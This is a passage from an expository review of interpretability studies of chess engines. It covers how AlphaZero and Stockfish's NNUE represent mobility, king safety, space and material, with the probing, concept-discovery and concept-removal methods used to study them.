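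Kramnik's published comments do not mention mobility. McGrath and colleagues write that "issues around mobility (king safety, attack, and defense)" arise after piece values, but they are using the word much more broadly than for the number of squares available to a piece. Kramnik saw less difference in positional play between the last two versions. Mobility and space are usually considered positional matters, so his comments suggest, if anything, that the program's handling of them changed little after 64,000 steps.

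The table compares the dates from each kind of evidence, in training steps.

| Evidence | Material | Mobility | King safety | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model, 2021 | From about 16,000 | From about 32,000 | From about 32,000 | Late and weak |
| Surrogate model, 2022 | Detectable at 2,000 | Detectable after 8,000, substantial from 32,000 | Detectable after 8,000, substantial from 32,000 | Detectable at 2,000 |
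| Discussion of openings | 10,000–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 | No date | No date |
| Kramnik's reading | Between 16,000 and 32,000 | Not mentioned | Between 32,000 and 128,000 | Not mentioned |

All the evidence puts king safety after material. Mobility probably comes after material too, though that order depends on the surrogate model alone.

### Agreement between training runs

A concept found in a single network could be an accident of its random starting weights. McGrath and colleagues therefore repeated the probing on a second network trained from a different random start and published a second set of plots. The surrogate model in the 2022 version covers three samples from each of three runs. Its 95% confidence intervals for mobility and king safety exclude zero from some point after 8,000 steps, which would be unlikely if the results for these concepts varied much between runs.

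The runs agreed much less about individual moves. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 (the Ruy Lopez), grandmasters now consider 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 about equally good. Four fully trained networks gave these probabilities:

| Training run | Probability of 3...Nf6 | Probability of 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly preferred one move, but the move depended on the run. When two moves are about equally good, self-play does little to favor either, and small early differences can grow. The networks learned mobility more consistently, so it probably reflects something that affects results in chess rather than the history of one run.

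*ASoT Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, relates the study to natural abstractions, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them. It points out that the surrogate model approximately recovered the familiar piece values of 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1. This gives the idea some support, because AlphaZero saw no human games. The repeated runs all used the same network design, search and training method, so they cannot show whether a very different learner would also come to value mobility.

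### A map of enemy moves in the third layer

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a later study that searched for concepts without human labels, calls this reliance on human knowledge a bias. McGrath and colleagues had begun to reduce it by using non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns.

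The activations after each block consist of 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Stacking the squares of many positions gives a table **Z** with 256 columns, and the method looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

$$\mathbf{Z} \approx \boldsymbol{\Omega}\mathbf{F}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Omega} \ge 0,\ \mathbf{F} \ge 0$$

Each row of **F** is a factor, a pattern across the 256 numbers, and **Ω** gives the amount of each factor on each square. Because neither matrix can contain negative numbers, factors can only add to each other, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Researchers then colour a chessboard by the amount of one factor on each square and try to work out what it represents.

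In layer 3, McGrath and colleagues found a factor that seems to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square. This factor is closely related to mobility, because adding up such counts over the board gives the opponent's total number of moves, apart from special cases such as castling and promotion.

In the Danish Gambit position with Black to move, an exact map would have a 4 on e2, which White's queen, king, light-squared bishop and king's knight can all reach. It would have a 3 on a3, d2 and f3, and smaller numbers elsewhere. The numbers on all 64 squares would add up to 48, the number of White moves that Shannon's formula uses.

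The network could hardly have produced such a map in a much earlier block. Each block contains two convolutions, each of which combines the information on a square with that on its immediate neighbours, so information travels about two squares per block. The position of a rook on one edge of the board can affect a square on the opposite edge only after about three blocks.

The value head could also easily turn this kind of map into a mobility score, because it condenses the numbers on each square and then takes a weighted sum over the board. The network would therefore not need to store total mobility anywhere in its 20 blocks. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights would then give a low r² for total mobility, even though the network could compute it with little further work.

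However, the map alone doesn't show what the network uses it for. The same information would also help with judging exchanges, since a player moving a piece to a square needs to know how many enemy pieces can capture it there. People arrived at the description by looking at coloured boards. The factor covers only the opponent's half of the mobility difference, and it doesn't separate good squares from bad ones, whereas Stockfish leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack.

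Layer 3 is also one of the easier layers to interpret. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in later layers, where the network would presumably represent any more advanced concept of a player's options.

### Other explanations for the mobility results

The probe results might be partly a by-product of learning the rules, because the policy head has to work out which moves are legal. The timing suggests this isn't the full explanation. The policy learns to favour legal moves very early, while the program is still playing at random, but the r² for mobility rises sharply only around 32,000 steps.

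Some of that delay could come from the opponent's half of the score. A network needs part of that information to play legally, since a king may not move to a square that an enemy piece attacks, but it does not need a complete list of the opponent's moves. The layer-3 factor suggests that the trained network computes much more of this information than legal play requires, probably because it helps the network choose good moves or predict results. In either case, the information would be more than a by-product of the rules.

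Material is a more serious problem for the surrogate model, because a player with an extra piece usually has extra moves. In the Danish Gambit position, removing White's light-squared bishop would also remove 63 of White's 145 units of mobility, by the Stockfish 12 values given earlier. The surrogate includes material as a separate score, which should remove most of this overlap, but it can remove all of it only if Stockfish's material score measures what AlphaZero responds to.

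An invented example shows how mobility could gain a weight by accident. Suppose AlphaZero's forecast depended only on the true worth of each side's pieces. Suppose also that Stockfish's material score had a correlation of 0.9 with that worth, and that mobility had a correlation of 0.5 with it, simply because more pieces have more moves. The two scores would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 with each other. Ordinary linear regression would give material a weight of 0.85 and mobility a weight of

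$$\frac{0.5 - 0.45 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.45^2} \approx 0.12$$

Mobility would seem to be about a seventh as important as material, even though the forecast did not use it. Positions where a queen is about to be captured show this kind of difference between Stockfish's static scores and the network's evaluations. Such an error could explain a small weight on mobility, but a large weight would need another cause, such as good piece placement.

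Using positions from human games makes it harder to separate mobility from piece placement. In these games, players mostly gain mobility by developing their pieces to good squares, and positions like Sämisch's, with many legal moves and no good ones, are rare. A network that measured how well the pieces stand would therefore match Stockfish's mobility score in nearly all the positions that the team used. Human games are still useful as test material because AlphaZero never trained on them, so a probe that works there detects something that carries over beyond the network's own games.

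McGrath and colleagues accept that their methods show correlation, not causation. They decided against causal methods because these require assumptions about how the concepts affect one another, which could be wrong. This is a reasonable worry for chess, since nobody knows whether AlphaZero represents mobility as a cause of king safety, a result of it, or neither.

The layer-3 factor would be a good target for an intervention that needs few such assumptions. A researcher could increase the factor on every square without moving the pieces, then run the remaining blocks. If the network uses the factor to measure the opponent's mobility, its forecast for the player to move should fall by similar amounts in quiet and tactical positions. If the network uses it only to evaluate exchanges, the forecast should change mainly in positions where pieces can capture each other.

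## AlphaZero: piece activity and space in concepts drawn from the network itself

McGrath and colleagues could only probe for concepts they had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the lines it chooses from those it rejects, and only then tried to work out what each direction might mean in chess. A revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

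### Extracting a concept from two lines of play

AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible continuations. From each tree, Schut and colleagues took the line that the search preferred and a line that it rated clearly lower or visited much less. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, where the choice might be arbitrary. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ be one layer's activations *t* half-moves into the preferred line and the rejected line. The concept is the vector **v** that solves

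$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it drives most of them to zero, as the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes did. The inequality needs a positive margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise meet every condition.

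Suppose a layer had only two activations. At one point, the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1), and at another by (2, −1). The smallest vector that scores the preferred line higher by at least 1 at both points is (0.5, 0). The second activation gets no weight because it is higher by 1 in the preferred line at one point and lower by 1 at the other.

A real layer has thousands of activations, so a single pair of lines leaves many possible answers. The team narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line. They also allowed the reverse inequality, in which the preferred line keeps a concept low. This matters for keeping options open because a plan may work by preventing something, such as counterplay by the opponent's pieces.

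The team searched two late layers, one at the end of the network's main body and one in the policy head. In the main-body layer, activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions out of a possible 16,384, and those for positions from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The raw inputs spanned almost the same number for both sets (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's positions were not simply more varied. The extra directions might represent concepts that human games lack, or the network may just make finer distinctions between positions from AlphaZero's games because it trained on them.

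Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, provide some support for searching late layers. They detected human concepts such as knight outposts in a different chess network with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

A vector can separate two lines in one position and mean nothing anywhere else. Schut and colleagues therefore discarded most of what they found.

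They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. Any concept that explains such a disagreement is probably one the network learned late. For each vector, they then collected prototypes, which are other positions where that vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the team used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They picked the latest version that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples the team plotted, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have.

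Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less than those trained on prototypes. However, the prototype-trained students also did better on random test positions, so the prototypes may partly be good chess lessons in general.

The novelty filter compares how well two sets of directions can rebuild the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

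The $\mathbf{u}^h$ are the main directions of the activations on human games, and the $\mathbf{u}^a$ are those on AlphaZero's games. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector more accurately than those from human games. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

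"Novel" here is defined by a score that compares sets of activations inside AlphaZero, so a human player may already have had an idea that counts as novel.

### The study with four grandmasters

To find out whether people could learn the concepts, the team recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same ones. The players first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The team didn't tell them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

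| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. If each concept is one observation, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which would make the gain fairly convincing at best.

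The design also doesn't establish what caused the improvement. There was no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The team accepts that the players may simply have learned to look for more complicated and counterintuitive moves, though it thinks players this experienced are less prone to that. The abstract calls the study preliminary, which seems right, since it gives some evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero's lines but very little about what they learn.

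### An example with space ahead of material and king safety

In one of the puzzles, for example, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2. In its main line, White first advances pawns on the kingside, losing one on h5, and brings a rook to h3. After 26.b4 Qxb4+ 27.Ka1, White gives up another pawn on f5 and trades a knight for a pawn on d5, but stands better by move 32.

In those moves Black captures three pawns and a knight, while White captures only twice, on d5 and a6. The surprising move is 26.b4, which gives up a pawn in front of White's king and lets Black's queen take it with check. In return, White's pieces become more active. The queen moves to b2, on the file the pawn left, and the rook on h3 crosses the board to attack Black's queen from a3. According to Schut and colleagues, 26.b4 gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black, contrary to the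 usual advice to put material and king safety first. The grandmaster who was given this puzzle missed the idea and, after seeing the line, called the b4 break "not natural".

In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 to provoke 9...h6, then retreats the bishop to e3, where it could have gone at once. A few moves later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if that pawn had not moved. So the plan depends on judging precisely how safe Black's king is.

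In an example from the preprint, AlphaZero plays g4 while a pawn down, and Schut and colleagues again describe a preference for space and active pieces over material. They fitted a graph linking the discovered vectors to Stockfish's evaluation terms and other labelled concepts, to relate the new concepts to familiar ones. In this example, the graph has a negative link to king safety, which is consistent with advancing pawns that might shelter a king.

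A link's weight depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. A negative link to king safety could therefore mean that the plan makes a king less safe, or that such plans arise mostly in positions where a king is already exposed. Neither would imply that AlphaZero places little importance on king safety.

The links to space are also open to interpretation. In the graph for the concept behind 21.Qd2 and 9.Bg5, the link from the concept to White's space is positive, but the link in the other direction is negative. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan increases space, and that this is easier when a player starts with little. That is plausible, but positive links in both directions would have been just as easy to explain.

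### How commentators describe AlphaZero's games

People who studied AlphaZero's play directly had already described it in similar terms. In DeepMind's commentary *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) discuss a 1,000-game match in which the program beat Stockfish with 155 wins and 6 losses. They write that AlphaZero makes its own pieces as active and mobile as possible and its opponent's as inactive as possible, and that it seems to value material less than is usual.

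Sadler and Regan (2019) give two examples of restriction in *Game Changer*. In one, a game they call "Endgame class", AlphaZero plays Black and lets White's knight take its advanced a-pawn, using the time to push another pawn to g3. That pawn and a bishop then keep White's king in the corner while a passed pawn decides the game.

In the final position White's king has one legal move. White's knight on f6 has eight, the most a knight can have, yet Sadler and Regan call it useless because it cannot help stop the passed pawn. Stockfish 12 would count six of those eight squares and give the knight a bonus, but it would not count the king's lack of moves as mobility. Restriction, as the commentators use the word, is thus closer to a lack of open options than to low mobility as programmers defined it.

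In "Risky rooks", AlphaZero, playing White, gives up a rook for a knight and shuts Black's queen in on h8. After White's 50th move, the queen can only go to g7, where a pawn would take it, or capture a rook on f6, where White's queen would recapture. White is four points behind by the usual piece values. Stockfish 12's mobility table could give White at most 116 + 30 = 146 middlegame units, a little over one pawn, for the difference in mobility between the two queens. Six moves later, Black gives up the queen for the rook and soon loses.

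Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, offers Sadler and Regan an explanation for this kind of difference. A traditional engine applies its mobility term in nearly every position, so the term's weight must be low to avoid skewing evaluations where mobility doesn't matter. A neural network can learn when mobility matters and give it much more weight in those positions. Lai is describing what the network could do, and did not test whether it does.

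### What such readings can show

Some of this evidence is easy to check, since anyone can count the material and the legal moves in "Risky rooks". The cause is harder to establish, because the commentators supplied the word "mobility" themselves. Two chapters of *Game Changer* have the word in their titles and use their games to illustrate it. Bruce Moreland's engine Ferret also gave the impression of playing for mobility, though it had no mobility term.

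The descriptions are not independent either. DeepMind's commentary attributes its remark about activity and mobility to Sadler. *Game changer* (Keene, 2019) is a review that reports the conclusion of Sadler and Regan's book, describing an aggressive, sacrificial style that keeps AlphaZero's own king safe. However, Sadler and Regan studied more than two thousand unpublished games, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a few lucky examples.

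A statistical check is possible because DeepMind released 210 of the games against Stockfish. Someone could count both sides' safe moves in positions with equal material, before either program's evaluation showed a clear advantage. Finding only that AlphaZero had more moves in the games it won would add little, because Slater found the same for human winners.

Even a clear result would not show whether the preference comes from the network or the search. Sadler and Regan explain that Stockfish values a position by its best line, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has examined, giving more weight to those it visits more. In one position from the match, after 64 steps of search, AlphaZero estimated its overall expected score at 65.7%, although it rated one move at 87.1%.

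Because AlphaZero's search averages over the moves it explores, it favours positions with several good moves, even if the network has no concept of keeping options open. Suppose the best move is worth 70% in each of two positions, while the other reasonable moves are worth 70% in the first and 40% in the second. If the search spends 60% of its effort on the best move, it values the first position at 70% and the second at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58%. A program that used only the best line would value them equally. Averaging also makes a position look better for AlphaZero when most of the opponent's replies are bad. The effect shrinks as the search concentrates on the best move, but it could contribute to a style that observers describe as active and restrictive.

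Schut and colleagues have the same problem, because their preferred lines also come from the search. Their vectors can at least be read from the network's activations, but only an intervention along a vector could show that the network uses it. Teaching the student network did not test this, because the team trained it on positions and moves without intervening along the vector.

### Familiar ideas with different priorities

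Most of the ideas in these games have human precedents. Sadler and Regan pair "Endgame class" with a 2007 game in which Magnus Carlsen shut in Vasily Ivanchuk's bishop with a pawn on e5 and exchanged rooks to keep a knight out of play. They pair "Risky rooks" with a game from 2000 in which Judit Polgar used a queen on f6 to tie down the enemy king and rook. Schut and colleagues write that the elements of their concepts are known individually, and that the surprise is in how AlphaZero combines them and where it applies them.

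They suggest that human players learn in advance which concepts matter in each kind of position, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one of their positions, Black's king is exposed on f8 and most players would continue the attack with 1.Rxh5. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 and regroups on the other wing, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

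However, AlphaZero cannot simply put less weight on material in every position, because the piece values that McGrath and colleagues fitted to its forecasts were close to the ones people use. More likely, it values material normally in most positions and departs from those values when activity or a trapped piece justifies it, as Lai's account would predict. Strong human players do this too, so AlphaZero differs from them only in how often and how far it departs.

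The evidence probably exaggerates that difference. Schut and colleagues filtered out concepts that human games represent equally well, and Sadler and Regan chose games that had something to teach. Both selections leave little room for positions where AlphaZero plays as a grandmaster would. AlphaZero also moved away from the Danish Gambit early on, which shows that it does not always choose activity over material.

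## Stockfish: a hand-written and a learned evaluation compared

From 2020 to 2023, Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network, and the same search could use either one. This allows a closer comparison than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero never had a hand-written evaluation, so researchers had to compare its network with another program's formulas.

### A small network trained on other engines' scores

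Stockfish's network is an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that Yu Nasu introduced for shogi in 2018. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced the chess version in August 2020. In a test of 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation, a gain of about 93 Elo.

The input is a list of yes-or-no facts about where the pieces stand in relation to each king. For Stockfish 14, the Chessprogramming wiki lists 64 king squares × 64 piece squares × 11 kinds of piece, or 45,056 inputs for each side. One input, for example, is 1 only when White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3. If the knight moves to g5, that input becomes 0 and another becomes 1, so the program can update the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them. This makes the network fast enough for a search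 as large as Stockfish's. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) estimates that Stockfish examines about 20 million positions per move, compared with 20,000 for AlphaZero.

The first layer condenses these inputs to 520 numbers per side. The network then uses one of eight sets of small layers, depending on the number of pieces on the board. The set's number is the number of pieces minus 1, divided by 4 and rounded down. The Danish Gambit position has 28 pieces, so it uses set 6. The output is a single score for the position.

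Some of AlphaZero's information about mobility may be a by-product of learning which moves are legal. Any information about mobility in Stockfish's network must have another source, because that network has no policy head.

Stockfish's network, however, learned to reproduce scores that engines had already given to positions, rather than learning purely from self-play. The first networks trained on millions of positions scored by a moderate-depth search, presumably using the hand-written evaluation, since Stockfish had no network yet. For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did. The Leela Chess Zero project welcomed this use of its data in *The importance of open data* (2021). In the TalkChess thread *NNUE training set generation*, the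 engine developer Connor McMonigle writes that Leela scored most of the positions. Another participant adds that recent Stockfish networks started from the weights of earlier ones.

The network could therefore have picked up programmers' ideas about mobility from Stockfish's older scores or from inherited weights. It could also have learned about mobility from the scores of Leela, which learned through self-play. Nobody has separated the effects of these three sources, so finding a concept of mobility in this network is weak evidence that self-play learners rediscover the idea. The comparison is more useful for showing how a learned evaluation differs from a hand-written one when the two don't have to match.

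### How much each concept explains

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) scored 100,000 positions from a Leela data set with both the hand-written and the learned evaluation of Stockfish 14.1. They also recorded the 13 terms of the hand-written evaluation, including mobility, king safety and space, and fitted a weighted sum of these terms to each evaluation. McGrath and colleagues had used much the same method for AlphaZero's value head, but with a tanh.

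The weights alone don't show how much a concept matters, because some terms vary by thousands of points and others by a few dozen. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here the result is the fitted sum's r². If *r*²(*S*) is the score using only the concepts in a set *S*, and there are *n* concepts in all, the Shapley value of concept *i* is

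$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[r^2(S \cup \{i\}) - r^2(S)\right]$$

A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to r² over every order in which the concepts could join the model. Suppose there were only two concepts, and material alone gave an r² of 0.50, mobility alone 0.10, and both together 0.54. Mobility adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.07. Material adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.44 if it comes second, so its value is 0.47. The two values sum to 0.54, the r² of the full model. Thirteen concepts can join in more than six billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the averages from a sample.

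The table shows the main results. The last two columns divide each value by its column's total over all 13 concepts.

| Concept | Network | Hand-written | Share, network | Share, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
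| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| **Total, all 13** | **0.749** | **1.000** | | |

The "winnable" correction lowers the score in endings that are hard to win, such as those where each side has one bishop and the bishops stand on opposite colours. Mobility has nearly the same share in the network as in the hand-written evaluation, while king safety loses most of its share.

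A feature with a 3% share can still matter to playing strength. In the hand-written column, mobility accounts for only 3.5% of an evaluation that certainly uses it, and programmers of other engines have measured gains of 60 to 130 Elo from adding such a term. Material dominates the total variation because many positions have large material differences, although strong players rarely need an evaluation function to judge those positions. Mobility matters more in close positions, which contribute little to r².

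#### Two totals that do not match

Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full model. They do for the hand-written evaluation, where the sum is 1.000 and the reported r² is 0.999. For the network, the sum is 0.749, but Pálsson and Björnsson report an r² of 0.497 and write that the concepts explain less than half of the variation. Pálsson's thesis reprints both figures and puts the share at about 50%, without explaining the difference.

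The two totals may come from different fits. Pálsson and Björnsson also tried a model that minimises absolute errors, which would have a lower r² on the same positions than one that minimises squared errors. This explanation is a guess, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. If the true total is 0.497 and every value shrinks in proportion, mobility's share is still about 3%. If the error affects some concepts more than others, the shares could change.

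#### Credit that mobility may borrow from material

One advantage of Shapley values listed in Pálsson's thesis is that a feature with no effect on a model's predictions gets a value of zero. This is true when a researcher switches the model's own inputs on and off, but not for this regression, because the concepts are correlated.

Suppose the network responded only to material, and mobility had a correlation of 0.2 with material. If these were the only two concepts in the model, mobility would have an r² of 0.2² = 0.04 by itself and would add nothing once material was included. Its Shapley value would be the average of these two contributions, 0.02, which is close to the 0.023 in the table. The real calculation has 11 more concepts, which would change the number, but a value this small cannot show that the network uses mobility.

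Another of their regressions gives slightly stronger evidence that mobility matters. It replaced the material term with separate counts of each type of piece and added simple features such as bishop pairs, doubled pawns and control of open files. Mobility received the largest weight after the five piece counts, ahead of passed pawns, threats and king safety. With regression weights, mobility is less likely to be credited with the effects of other features, though well-placed pieces could still explain the result, as they could for AlphaZero.

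All these measures also miss any concept that affects both players equally, a limit that Pálsson points out for surrogate models in general. Mobility enters as a difference between the players, so the score is the same whether both have 40 moves or both have 20, even though each player has more options with 40.

### Why the two evaluations disagree about king safety

The network evaluates attacks well, so Pálsson and Björnsson reject the idea that king safety's low value means the network takes little account of the king. They searched their positions for cases where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides and studied the disagreements by hand.

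In one of Pálsson and Björnsson's examples, Black's queen on a3 and rook on a8 seem to threaten White's king on c1. The hand-written evaluation rates Black's position higher, mainly because of king safety. The network rates White's slightly higher, which Pálsson and Björnsson consider correct. White has two extra pawns, one of them a passed pawn on d6, and White's queen on b2 stands next to Black's, so exchanging queens would end most of the attack.

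They found that the hand-written evaluation often overestimates the danger when a queen or rook can attack the king immediately. The formula helps explain this error, since it adds danger points for a safe check whether or not anything follows from it. Black's rook can give such a check from c8, which adds 1,084 points in Stockfish 12. The network can learn from its training scores that many of these checks achieve nothing.

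The network also detects some tactics without any search. In another position, White has a knight on e4 against Black's extra rook. The knight can move to f6, where it attacks both Black's king on g8 and a rook on d7. The network scores the position in White's favour, while the hand-written evaluation needs a search to find the fork. McGrath and colleagues found similar abilities in AlphaZero and suggested that they came from learning a policy alongside the value. Stockfish's network has no policy, so learning to predict the value is evidently enough. But the scores it learned to copy came from engines that searched ahead or had policies of their own, so its training may have included that knowledge indirectly.

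These examples support the view that the network has its own, better measure of king safety, but Pálsson and Björnsson describe only a few, chosen from positions where the two evaluations disagree. The researchers suggest adjusting the hand-written term to match the network more closely. If the adjusted term also made Stockfish play better with the hand-written evaluation, that would be much stronger evidence.

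The network could likewise have its own measure of mobility. The similar shares in the table suggest that the two evaluations differ less on mobility than on king safety, but the shares could also be similar if the network had no such measure and mobility only appeared to matter because it correlates with material.

### Probes on the first layer

Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted linear probes to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. The r² for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the r² for space hardly changed. King safety and threats had the lowest scores in the hidden layer, and material had the highest.

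Pálsson and Björnsson take the general increase as a sign that the network learns to represent these concepts. This is less convincing than it would be for AlphaZero, because the first layer begins by taking weighted sums of the input. A linear probe also takes a weighted sum, so in principle it could recover anything in those sums directly from the input. Only the next operation, which cuts off values that are too low or too high, can add something new. Some of the increase may also occur because a probe is much easier to fit to about a thousand numbers than to tens of thousands of inputs. In later work, they probed the second layer instead, because the first is still so close to the input.

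### Removing concepts from the training data

The 2023 results did not establish whether a concept's probe score is related to its importance. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson tested this by training Stockfish networks on data that excluded every position with a given concept. Training one network takes about 12 hours on a single graphics card, so they could train each one from scratch. The training program replaced the excluded positions with others, which kept the amount of training the same.

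Each handicapped network then played the regular one 3,000 times at each of three search depths: 14, 15 and 16 half-moves.

| Positions removed | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
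| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The order fits what chess players believe, and the irrelevant pawn pattern made no significant difference. Pálsson and Björnsson also checked that the deletions changed the networks' piece values as intended. The network trained without one-sided queen advantages valued a queen about half a pawn lower than the regular network did. The one trained without bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight.

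The losses may be small because a network can learn most of a queen's value from positions where both sides have one, and because a search of 14 or more half-moves can often find the consequences that the evaluation misses. The figures measure how much the missing positions helped a program with a deep search, so they probably understate how much the concept matters to the evaluation itself.

#### What the probe scores predicted

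Pálsson and Björnsson fitted linear, decision-tree and small neural-network probes to the second layer, using a million positions from online games. The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost identical probe scores, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much Elo.

Across the six concepts, the correlation between probe score and Elo loss was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.68 for the trees and 0.73 for the neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson call these correlations moderate. They are also very uncertain because they rest on six data points, and a rough 95% interval around 0.73 runs from −0.2 to 0.97.

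They also tested whether probe scores could predict Elo loss. They fitted a line from probe score to Elo loss on five concepts, used it to predict the loss for the sixth, and repeated this for each concept. With the linear probe, the average error was 9.6 Elo. Guessing the average of the other five losses each time would give an error of about 10.2 Elo, so the linear probe scores were almost useless for estimating a concept's importance.

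Pálsson and Björnsson got better results with a different measure. They probed each handicapped network for the concept it had never seen and subtracted that score from the regular network's. With the neural-network probe, this drop correlated with Elo loss at 0.92, and the average error fell to 3.7 Elo. The scores fell noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. For example, a probe could read the knight-pair advantage about equally well from the regular network and from one that had never trained on such an advantage. Evidently a network can make a concept readable to a probe just by processing where the pieces stand.

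Subtracting an untrained network's score did not help (correlations were between 0.64 and 0.72), so this control is a poor guide to how much a concept matters to play.

#### Information that a linear probe misses

Pálsson and Björnsson also found that linear probes can miss information. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. The trained network rebuilt positions almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained facts such as whether White has a queen. Yet during training, the linear probe's accuracy on the compressed numbers rose and then fell, while the accuracy on the rebuilt position kept rising or stayed at 100%. The neural-network probe followed the true trend much better.

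This experiment shows the drawback of McGrath and colleagues' choice of weak probes, at least in a small network that heavily compresses its information. It also weakens the evidence from the low king-safety scores in Stockfish's first layer, because Pálsson and Björnsson used only a linear probe there.

Lomasov and colleagues had more trouble detecting human concepts in the deeper layers of a chess network, although those layers support stronger play. This also suggests that how easily people can interpret a layer is a poor guide to its usefulness. Detection became significantly less accurate in Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, so some of the original accuracy probably depended on familiar openings.

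### Why mobility is hard to remove

Mobility was not among the six concepts. It is a poor candidate for deletion because almost every position has some difference in mobility. It would have met Pálsson and Björnsson's other condition, that a concept can disappear later in a game, since one exchange can end a mobility advantage.

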